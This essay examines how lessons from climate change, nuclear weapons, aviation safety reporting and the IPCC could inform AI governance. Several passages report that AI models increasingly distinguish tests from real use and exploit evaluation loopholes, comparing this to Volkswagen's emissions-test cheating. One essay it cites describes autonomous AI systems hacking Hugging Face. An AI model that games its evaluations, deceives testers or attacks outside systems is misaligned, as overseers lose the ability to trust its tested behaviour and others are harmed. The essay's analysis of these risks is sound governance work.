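# Lessons from climate change and other risks for governing artificial intelligence

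## Why people turn to climate change and other risks to govern AI

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The field is young, but social scientists have spent decades studying how societies respond to climate change, nuclear power, ozone loss, biotechnology, aviation and industrial accidents, and people who work on AI increasingly borrow from their findings. Dafoe (2022) argues in *AI Governance* that the field should be broad, partly because lessons from one AI problem carry over to others. Borrowing from climate policy takes this idea much further, by applying lessons across technologies that have little in common physically.

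AI governance tries to prevent different kinds of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, sorts them into three groups. The first is malicious use, in which people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is malfunctions, which range from unreliability to, in the worst case, loss of human control. The third is systemic risks from wide adoption, which may disrupt labour markets or reduce people's autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar division and adds a scale of severity, on which a harm is catastrophic once it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and existential if humanity could never recover from it.

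Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make many of the early decisions about testing and release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of stronger models. Bengio and colleagues report that most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for AI; older laws on product liability or data protection applied to AI only incidentally. Efforts beyond single jurisdictions include national safety institutes, a series of summits and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank on international affairs, expects these efforts to produce a patchwork of institutions rather than a single world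 body. Some institutions would admit every state, some would admit only like-minded states, and others would also include companies and civil society.

Nobody can yet say with much confidence which measures for governing AI work, partly because few of the rules have been in force long enough to have a record. Testing may not provide the missing evidence either. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do nothing, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. For existential harms, waiting can't resolve the dilemma, since nobody could apply the lesson afterwards. Evidence from other risks is attractive under these conditions because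 at least some of the outcomes are already known.

### Some shared vocabulary

Economists describe climate change as an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who took no part in it. A company that burns coal keeps the revenue from the electricity, while the warming affects the whole planet. A frontier developer that releases a model too early is in a similar position, because strangers bear part of the harm if a criminal misuses the model. In comments on US rules for cost-benefit analysis, LawAI treats pandemics and climate change as global externalities, which countries cannot handle efficiently if each counts only its own costs and benefits.

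A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. This tempts countries to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others. A country might burn cheap fuel, for example, while its neighbours cut back. AI safety fits this definition less clearly. A developer that makes its product more reliable can sell more of it, so part of the benefit is private. Preventing a pandemic that someone designed with a model's help is much closer to the climate case, because everyone gains, including developers and governments that spent nothing on it.

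People also confuse hazard with risk. A hazard is anything that can do harm. Risk also depends on exposure (who or what the hazard could affect) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). A cyclone over empty ocean is a hazard that puts almost nobody at risk. An AI model that can find flaws in software is a hazard too, and the risk it poses depends on who can use it and how quickly hospitals and banks repair their systems. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identifies climate change and AI as the two most transformative processes because either could create or amplify other hazards and also change exposure and vulnerability. Policymakers can reduce risk by acting on the hazard, exposure or vulnerability, which climate advocates, by one account below, were slow to accept.

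### The climate regime and the other sources

The climate regime is the set of treaties and institutions through which states deal with global warming. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979. In 1988 the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science, the social and economic effects and the possible responses, and the panel has since produced six rounds of assessment reports (*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025). The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change followed in 1992 and committed its members in general terms to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) then set binding targets for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement (2015) had each country set its own targets.

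Observers disagree about whether climate governance has succeeded. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes slow, hard progress that has brought solar power below the price of coal. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, considers climate institutions insufficient, though far larger than the handful of underfunded institutes that deal with loss of control over AI. This disagreement matters for AI governance because people can treat the same climate treaty as a model to follow or as a warning.

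Climate change is only one source of lessons for governing AI, and nuclear technology has probably attracted the most systematic attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear technology, covering the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. In one example, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because key ideas would leak at a similar rate, leaving rivals close behind and little time for that work. The inference assumes only that secrets leak from well-guarded laboratories, not that AI models closely resemble bombs. Hatz finds that much of the literature uses the nuclear record in this way,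 and that writers also use it for concepts, for warnings and to open ambitious proposals to discussion.

People also draw lessons from the ozone treaties, biotechnology and industrial accidents. Aviation offers a more modest model, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA runs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk pointed to this system as an answer to companies' reluctance to give data directly to their regulators.

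### Attempts at transfer

Transfer here means using a finding about one risk to predict or design the response to another. Researchers were trying this before the current generation of AI systems existed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), for example, drew on history for lessons in designing institutions. Industry took up the idea too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI unit, told the Guardian in October 2023 that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Microsoft's *Global governance goals and lessons for AI* (2024) introduced a book of such lessons. Companies whose products would be regulated have an obvious interest in which precedents people use, though that doesn't make the companies' choices wrong.

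The broadest early attempt is *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, a book chapter by four researchers (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022). It covers biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, each chosen for a particular resemblance to AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where three of the four worked, explains these resemblances in a text of the same name. Biotechnology, like AI, is risky and has many beneficial uses. Two of its controversies show how disputes over such a technology could play out: scientists' debate at the 1975 Asilomar conference over safeguards for the new technique of recombining DNA, and the continuing argument over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. AI, like nuclear weapons, may be important to major military powers, so the first race to build nuclear weapons may show what a race to build AI would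 be like. According to Hatz, the chapter also suggests that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure might let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

The chapter includes global warming because powerful corporations seeking profit help to cause it, as they help to cause AI risk. The fossil fuel industry has tried to play down the danger, and AI companies could do the same. No one builds asteroids or profits from them, but the chapter includes them because an impact could be severe and because of what the researchers call the "giggle factor". Officials learned to take asteroid impact seriously even though it once sounded too silly for serious policy.

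From the four histories Baum and colleagues draw four general lessons:

1. The extreme severity of a global risk may not be enough to motivate action against it.
2. People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings influence how they perceive a global risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.
3. Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed or fail according to whether the people who stand to lose from them give their support.
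4. Broader social and political conditions heavily shape both the risks and the efforts to address them.

Some of these lessons are better supported than others. The lesson about severity is that governments can neglect a grave danger, and one case is enough to show that. The lesson about losers concerns how often something happens, which four cases picked for their resemblance to AI cannot establish. It needs support from the much larger literature on industry influence. A legislator can use the lessons to predict where resistance to a safety law will come from, but they offer little guidance on what the law should say.

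Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look only to climate change policy for lessons about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a more abstract reason for looking to climate policy and public health. AI increasingly behaves as a complex system, with feedback loops and cascading effects, and policymakers in both fields have long had to deal with such systems.

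Practitioners have also contributed lessons. *Notes from the other existential risk* is a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change, and who found the form of the debates familiar when reading about AI safety. The essay offers five lessons, each based on a mistake the writer admits.

One essay argues that the climate movement's targets of 2°C and then 1.5°C focused attention but led many people to imagine 1.5°C as a cliff edge, whereas the science described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain that all was not lost. Arguments over exactly when artificial general intelligence will arrive may mislead people in the same way, and the essay recommends looking for preparations that hold up in any scenario.

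The movement also treated adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the damage from warming, as surrender. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as a kind of laziness. He had changed his mind by 2008, but by then climate policy had neglected adaptation for years. The parallel in AI is work to make society more resilient to powerful systems. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a centre for AI governance, who argue that controlling which systems get developed becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

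The third error was writing China off as a wrecker, as many climate advocates did after the failed Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, though it is still by far the largest emitter. The essay recommends verifying what China does on AI without treating it as a permanent adversary.

Climate advocates also assumed that facts and fear would persuade people. They relied on graphs, the 97 per cent agreement among scientists and warnings of doom, and many people responded with denial and helplessness. The essay compares this with a survey by the AI company Anthropic, in which 64 per cent of respondents named job loss as a worry and 27 per cent named AI acting outside its makers' intentions, the least common answer.

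Finally, they overestimated what a crisis can do. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistan floods of 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. The essay adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid transformation requires a crisis, a disruptive movement, and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements. According to the essay, AI has plenty of policy ideas and had something like a crisis in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but it lacks a disruptive movement.

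The campaigner's first-hand account has some value as evidence, but no one can test whether better slogans in the 1990s would have reduced emissions. The choice of lessons also seems to depend on who is choosing. The campaigner drew lessons about campaigning. *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, an energy researcher's essay published in Resources the same year, draws policy lessons from much of the same history: guardrails against unlikely catastrophes, benefits for communities that host new infrastructure, a public wealth fund and support for displaced workers. It does not discuss building a movement. Both essays acknowledge that AI differs from climate change in important ways, especially speed.

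### How behavioural science came late to the climate

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on climate change early on, offers a scholarly counterpart to the practitioner's complaint about facts and fear. In 1979 the US Department of Energy commissioned the American Association for the Advancement of Science to help draw up a twenty-year research plan on carbon dioxide. Four of the project's working groups studied effects on oceans and ice, the living world, economies and geopolitics. Fischhoff joined a fifth, which considered how people and institutions might respond. He recalls that participants already understood that "the probable outcome is beyond human experience". The behavioural agenda had five projects, on topics ranging from the hidden judgments in experts' analyses to the conflicts that unequal effects would create between nations. The projects still seem relevant to him.

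The 1980 presidential election ended the plan. Physical scientists generally protected enough of their climate work to keep going, but behavioural scientists had no programmes to protect and took part in only a few projects over the next quarter of a century.

The exclusion of behavioural scientists began with a change of government. It lasted, according to Fischhoff, because the discipline that reaches a problem first sets the priorities and directs the money. Climate models represented human behaviour only through aggregates such as total energy consumption, so behavioural findings went unused unless someone translated them into the models' terms. Review panels full of physical scientists saw little in the behavioural proposals that they recognised as science. When budgets shrank, the disciplines that had joined last were often cut first. Physical scientists also assumed that the facts,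 once certain enough, would persuade the public without further effort, which left the public argument open to interest groups willing to make claims before the facts were certain. Fischhoff also faults behavioural scientists, few of whom made the effort to work with climate modellers, which would have taken years of immersion that academic departments did not reward.

Vested interests were powerful, and he doesn't claim to know whether including behavioural scientists early on would have made a difference. He is also a behavioural scientist arguing for more behavioural science. His account of how the exclusion worked is stronger than his suggestion about its effects, because it rests on things he could observe, such as who sat on the panels and which variables the models contained.

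Fischhoff's account bears on the first lesson of Baum and colleagues. Like the climate practitioner, he describes a community that expected the enormity of the problem to motivate people, and found that it didn't motivate them enough. The three sources agree, but they all draw on the same climate history, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

Fischhoff names machine learning, the technique behind current AI, among the next problems on which behavioural scientists might be consulted early. Some signs suggest that AI could repeat the climate pattern, in which the first discipline involved took charge. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that a machine-learning conference lead the work of building agreement for policymakers. The senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, but this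 is only mildly reassuring, because the 1979 project also had a working group on economic and geopolitical effects and behavioural research still fell away. Lack of time may be a bigger problem. Fischhoff notes that while behavioural research on the climate languished, companies and governments built buildings and transport systems that limited later options. AI developers have already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

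## How a lesson is carried from one risk to another, and when it fails

When Tennessee cut class sizes, children's reading scores rose. The same policy failed in California. California had moved quickly and on a large scale, so it needed many more teachers and had to hire people with less experience or training. It also needed more classrooms, and took the space from activities that had been helping children learn. The mistake was to treat a true finding about Tennessee as enough to predict what would happen in California.

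Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, use this case to distinguish "it worked there" from "it will work here", two claims that people often confuse. Lessons for AI from climate treaties or air safety have to carry over between settings that differ much more than the two American states do.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

*Evidence-Based Policy* (Weinberger, 2014), a review of Cartwright and Hardie's book of the same name, sets out the three premises of the reasoning they recommend: the policy had a good effect somewhere, it can play the same causal role in the new place, and the new place has the support factors. Support factors are the conditions a cause needs to have the effect it had elsewhere, such as the teachers and classrooms that California lacked.

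A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu illustrates the premise about causal roles. Officials gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it, and nutrition improved. Bangladesh copied the programme, but nutrition did not improve, because there the mother-in-law usually decides who in the family gets the food. The lesson might have carried over if it had been "educate whoever controls the food" instead of "educate the mother".

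Weinberger writes the Tamil Nadu case as an equation:

I = a₁ + a₂I₀ + a₃BE + a₄Z

I is the infant's health, I₀ is its earlier health, E is the mother's education, B stands for the support factors and Z for all other causes. The a's are the weights of the terms. The equation multiplies B by E, so if the family has no food to hand out, B is zero and the mother's education makes no difference. A government that copies the visible part of a foreign policy without its support factors may therefore get no benefit, when it expected at least a weaker version of the original result.

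Cartwright and Hardie think similarity is the wrong test of whether a lesson from one setting applies to another, as the World Bank's *Why similarity is the wrong concept for external validity* explains. People who argue about AI usually apply this test when they ask whether it is similar enough to nuclear weapons or to climate change. No two settings match in every respect, and a long list of resemblances doesn't show that those resemblances matter. AI models and aircraft can differ in many ways and still share the few features that a particular safety measure depends on.

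For AI governance, this reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. State the finding, with the evidence for it.
2. Identify the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that produced the result.
3. List the support factors that the mechanism needs.
4. Check whether each of them exists for AI.
5. Predict what will happen, and say what outcome would show the prediction to be wrong.

Identifying the mechanism by which a policy works can change how it should be designed. Hardie and Cartwright give the example of security cameras in car parks. If the cameras deter thieves, the owner should make them visible. If they help police catch thieves in the act, the owner should hide them and make sure police are nearby. Similarly, an auditor of AI developers should advertise the visit to deter carelessness but arrive unannounced to uncover concealment. To find support factors, Hardie and Cartwright suggest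 a premortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how it happened.

Weinberger thinks the method is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. Suppose California had had enough teachers, but fewer per pupil than Tennessee. Smaller classes might still have helped if the teachers were better, but nobody could tell from a list of support factors whether they would have. There is also more than one way to generalise from a case. "Educate the person who supervises the child" is as general as "educate whoever controls the food" but gives different advice, and nobody could choose between them by looking only at Tamil Nadu. Weinberger proposes measuring how much of an effect runs through each intermediate step. That takes experiments, which can't be run on past events such as the negotiations over the ozone layer, so historical lessons for AI will mostly be useful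 for ruling out bad proposals.

### Mechanisms, designs and metaphors

Toby Ord borrowed a mechanism from Soviet espionage to reason about AI secrets. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* does this more abstractly, drawing on behaviour that AI shares with other complex systems, from insect colonies to financial markets. In such systems, a small failure can spread and become a large one. Many AI products rely on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt), so a small defect in the model can appear in all of them.

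The paper's most useful lesson comes from epidemics. Closing borders does the most good before a disease has spread, which is also when officials know the least about it. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. This plausibly applies to a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool, which could do its damage within hours. It is less clear that it applies to the gradual loss of jobs in a profession, where officials may have years to correct course. Calling AI a complex system doesn't show which of these cases a given harm resembles.

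The paper also recommends adaptive rules like those in environmental policy. It finds that four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union include ways to make changes, but none specifies what information should prompt a change. A drawback of flexibility is that rules can be easy to undo, as a 2023 US executive order was when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

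Other people borrow the design of an institution. The newsletter Regroup Playbook proposes an AI counterpart to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. When more than fifty nations met in Chicago in 1944 to plan ICAO, the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted an authority that would allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. As one American delegate said, "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather." ICAO still sets technical standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Its AI counterpart would likewise handle safety standards, leaving export controls and access to computing power to smaller groups of countries.

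The design worked because states could agree on weather reports without conceding anything in their dispute over routes. AI probably doesn't allow such a clean separation. A shared test for whether a model can break into computer networks is a safety standard, but rivals can also learn something about military strength from the results. Regroup Playbook similarly scrutinizes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders have proposed as a template. The IAEA polices scarce materials and state-run plants, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again.

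Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, compares four whole systems of governance on how centralised they are, how strictly they enforce rules, how easily they adapt, who controls them and how wide a range of harms they cover:

- Aviation has central standards, strict enforcement and a narrow focus on safety.
- Climate governance lets countries choose their own policies, with much monitoring and little enforcement.
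- Organic food relies heavily on private certifiers, and producers can often pick a favourable auditor or label.
- Open-source software depends on volunteers and openness, with no formal enforcement.

Schiff finds that AI governance divides work most like the climate model, with states agreeing on broad principles internationally and deciding the details at home. Private auditing of AI looks more like the organic food model, and the European Union's large fines look more like the aviation model. Schiff aims to forecast where AI governance is heading, so the comparison isn't a guide to which system a government should choose. The organic food case does show, though, that auditors have a reason to be lenient when their customers can go elsewhere, as AI companies already can wherever they hire their own auditors.

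Metaphors are the loosest form of borrowing. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" and "alien" to "the new electricity". It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it or what side effects it has. A metaphor can determine which rules seem natural, even though it doesn't predict anything by itself. In lawsuits over image generators, plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, which implies infringement. Defenders compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which implies that copyright law doesn't apply or that the use is fair.

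Metaphors influence people's views only to a degree. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, but most still preferred law and order. Metaphors may do more harm when readers don't notice them in a proposal for an institution. Maas points out that proposals modelled on the IAEA or the IPCC bring in assumptions about which of AI's problems need a global response. Calling for an "IAEA for AI", for example, suggests that AI is like a nuclear bomb without giving an argument for the comparison.

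### A worked example: confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting scheme, which pilots distrusted because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it still does so through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

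The finding is that pilots and controllers will report their own mistakes if the reports are unlikely to hurt them, and that the reports expose dangers before anyone dies. The system has received well over a million reports, which is strong evidence that people are willing to report. It is harder to establish that the reports save lives, because flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better engines and instruments, and nobody can say exactly how much the reports contributed.

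Near-miss reporting works because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If enough people report them to one place, analysts can spot a hazard, such as a confusing chart, before it causes an accident. This requires a safe place to send reports, a reason to send them, and colleagues elsewhere who face the same hazard.

NASA is a neutral recipient because it can't punish pilots and doesn't compete with airlines. Its staff remove identifying details before a report enters the database, so the FAA learns about the hazard without learning who reported it. AI companies have only partial substitutes. Schiff mentions public databases of AI incidents, but these can't easily capture a near miss that never left the company. Independent evaluators have begun to get staff-level access at some frontier developers, according to Regroup Playbook, but they see only the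 companies that let them in. The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers cooperate on safety, belongs to the industry. A government could create a neutral recipient fairly easily, perhaps within a standards body that has no power to punish.

Pilots have a reason to report their mistakes because doing so gives them limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and much of AI governance is still voluntary, so regulators in many places have few penalties to waive. The European Union has more to offer because it can impose large fines. Companies may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than they fear regulators, and a waiver like the FAA's does not protect them from either.

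Airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a hazard that one crew discovers threatens the others. Businesses that build on the same foundation model also share equipment, so a hospital's report of a flaw could protect a bank that uses the same model. Even separate models may share weaknesses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that an attack that works on one model can also work on others with a similar architecture.

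A premortem reveals two more conditions that aviation meets easily. The first is that reports do not help competitors. A pilot's account of a confusing chart gives rival airlines no advantage, but a developer's account of a failed training run may reveal how the company trains its models. The second is that people notice near misses. A crew that nearly hits a ridge usually finds out, but a developer may never notice that a model behaved well only because it was being tested.

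Confidential reporting should therefore work best for attacks and misuse that affect many users of one model. It should work less well for failures inside rival companies' training runs, and worst for misbehaviour that a model conceals. A scheme in a country whose regulator can't penalise anyone should attract few candid reports from developers. If such a scheme received many anyway, immunity would matter less than the aviation record suggests, and the companies' safety culture might matter more.

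### AI beside climate change, nuclear weapons and aviation

The conditions that decided the aviation case, such as whether people can observe a failure, come up in many other attempts to apply a lesson from one risk to another. AI doesn't match any of the three most popular sources of lessons on all of these conditions, though several of the ratings are debatable.

| | AI | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Aviation |
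|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | New abilities appear within months | Damage builds over decades and centuries | A war could take hours; a weapons programme takes years | Crashes take minutes; aircraft designs last decades |
| **Number of actors** | Few frontier developers, very many users | Every country and billions of emitters | Nine armed states | Few large manufacturers, many airlines, over 190 states in ICAO |
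| **Measurability of harm** | Poor for the gravest harms | Good for emissions and temperature, weaker for local damage | Inspectors can count warheads, but nobody can measure the chance of war | Good, because crashes are visible and investigators study them |
| **Agreement among experts** | Low on catastrophic risk | High on the human cause | High on the effects of a blast, low on how well deterrence works | High |
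| **Private benefit** | High | High for producers and users of fossil fuels | Low outside the arms industry | High, and passengers avoid unsafe airlines |
| **Military value** | High | Low | Very high | High, but civil rules exempt military aircraft |
| **Reversibility** | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that others have copied | Very low | States can dismantle warheads but can't undo a war | High, because regulators can ground a fleet |
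| **Can the hazard respond to its controls?** | Possibly | No | No | No |

The difference in speed between climate change and AI affects almost every lesson from climate policy. *Resources* puts the greatest climate risks decades or even centuries ahead, whereas some AI experts describe catastrophes within the next several years. Climate institutions had thirty years of summits in which to improve, and AI institutions may not have that long.

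The last row sets AI apart from all three sources. A wing bends on a test rig much as it does in flight, so a certificate based on the test is evidence of how the wing will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a regulator who copies aviation's certificates has to check a support factor that aviation could take for granted, namely that behavior in tests matches behavior in use. People have always responded to controls, as when polluters hide emissions or states hide weapons. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an unusually close precedent, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests lasted. But engineers wrote that deception into the software, whereas an AI model might learn to deceive its testers without anyone intending it.

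### Objections to reasoning from other risks

Anyone who looks through enough history can find a precedent for the policy they already prefer. The Rockefeller Foundation, in a discussion of AI metaphors, recalls that officials in Lyndon Johnson's government argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, was a reason to stand firm, while another precedent, France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, was a reason to stay out. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use such comparisons to think through decisions as well as to justify them. If Khong is right, a bad analogy can change what leaders decide.

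Sincere people with good information can also go wrong in this way. In 1976, two recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers (Sencer and Millar, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, 2006). *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) recounts how officials, with 1918 in mind, began a mass vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came. Preparing for one was defensible. But a pandemic also needs a virus that keeps spreading, and nobody had found this one spreading outside the base. Officials could have made the vaccine and held it until they saw signs of spread.

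Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials how to use history, devised a remedy in *Thinking in Time*. Before acting, decision-makers list what they know, what is unclear and what they only presume, and they write down the likenesses and differences of any analogy someone offers. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes the aim as slowing the "plunge toward action". A similar checklist from NASA adds a question about what new evidence might change a presumption. In a debate about racing a rival to powerful AI, officials would list as known that armed forces want the technology, and as unclear how far behind the rival is. They may be presuming that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and the nuclear precedent can lead them to mistake that presumption for fact.

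Listing the differences between past risks and AI doesn't prevent an advocate from choosing only the cases that support their argument. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, matches thirteen dangers of superintelligent AI with historical cases. Its chapter on unequal power includes Cortés and the Aztecs, Pizarro and the Incas, and rabbits in Australia. These cases show that the idea of a more capable newcomer taking over isn't pure fantasy, but they don't show how often it happens. For that, the essay would also have to count the cases in which the stronger side lost, as the United States did in Vietnam.

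Another complaint is that people learn little about what to do from failures, which make up much of the record of climate governance. Josephine Schwab, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2026 essay that the AI safety community ignores what climate governance learned about systemic risk, lock-in and precaution. A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels seemed true but offered few "actionable implications", and mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely. Schwab agreed that the essay was mainly diagnostic, then offered three recommendations.

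One proposal was to make specific capability benchmarks legally binding, so that developers could not deploy a model until they had met them. Schwab credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, to measurable indicators that scientists gave to policymakers. AI has weaker indicators, and Schwab concedes that benchmarks are difficult to set when systems change so fast. Another proposal was to penalize countries that leave an international agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, whereas countries could leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. Trade restrictions could work for AI if countries outside the agreement badly need the members' chips or markets, but they won't be enough if one careless country can undo everyone else's efforts. The last proposal was to campaign through political channels that climate groups and others have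 already built. This doesn't require AI to resemble climate change, but where political parties are divided over climate, using those channels could divide them over AI safety too.

The reader was right about the essay, but Schwab's answer shows that a failure can produce advice once someone has identified why it happened. That advice is still weaker than advice drawn from a success. Even if Paris failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, a version with penalties might not have succeeded, since some countries might never have joined. The Kyoto Protocol had binding targets, and the United States never ratified it. Schwab's longer text, *Governing the Unprecedented*, suggests that solar geoengineering is a closer match to AI than emissions are. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and a few actors could begin it on everyone's behalf. But geoengineering has no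 record of successful governance to copy either.

Some people reject drawing lessons from other risks because they consider AI unprecedented. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) calls modern AI a fundamentally new concept and doubts that anyone understands it well enough to draw confident analogies. Schiff, after comparing four precedents, concedes that AI may leave us with "the least to learn from precedent".

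Novelty weakens a lesson most when the lesson depends on how the hazard behaves, as with the aviation engineer's trust in a test rig. Many lessons depend instead on how officials, companies and voters behave. An auditor who is afraid of losing a client has much the same motives whether auditing free-range eggs or a language model. Speed still matters for these lessons, because AI may develop too fast for institutions to respond. Schiff's evidence on this is mixed. Generative AI took most policymakers by surprise in the early 2020s, but the European Union quickly made significant changes to its draft AI Act, and several governments founded safety institutes. Schiff leaves open whether laws and agencies can change as quickly once they exist.

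## How scientific findings become evidence that governments accept

An assessment body reviews existing research and reports to governments on the state of knowledge. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Its assessments differ from ordinary literature reviews because governments take part throughout, from outlining the report to agreeing on each sentence of the summary, and a government that has agreed to a sentence finds it awkward to reject later.

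### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's member states first decide whether to produce a report and when it should appear. A scoping meeting of officials, academics and observer organisations then drafts an outline, with chapter titles and a few bullet points under each, which the member states must approve. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on IPCC meetings observed between 2014 and 2022, finds that arguments over content begin at this stage. For example, some oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" to steer attention away from the main cause of warming.

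Governments and scientific organisations then nominate experts. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, the bureaux that lead the IPCC's working groups choose the authors. These elected groups of scientists appoint lead authors to write each chapter, coordinating lead authors to manage it, and review editors to help the authors deal with comments. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 other contributors for the physical science part of the Fifth Assessment Report.

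Under IPCC procedures (2018), experts review the first draft of a report, and experts and governments review the second. The authors learn from the governments' comments which sentences governments will object to. According to De Pryck, authors can respond by censoring themselves, though they may also keep a sentence and prepare to defend it.

In the last stage of an IPCC report, governments meet, usually for a week, to go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". The much longer chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments acknowledge, without discussing each line, that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. During approval, the authors judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters. When a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room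 or in the corridor. When many delegations are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, which can meet for days. The sentence then returns to the full meeting, and governments approve it once nobody asks to speak against it. If no wording satisfies everyone, the governments can record the disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

Authors have some power, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis of the Fifth Assessment. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

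### What approval buys and costs

Approval makes the findings partly the governments' own. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that "your own governments" had approved the latest report. Delegates generally expect that nobody will question an approved statement in later treaty talks. Campaigners have also begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in court.

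Governments that approve a scientific report's summary can still distance themselves from the report. After approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States recorded in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At the next climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report, since others might use it to demand stricter action. Approval didn't make these governments act on the science, but it left them arguing over whether to "welcome" a text they had already approved.

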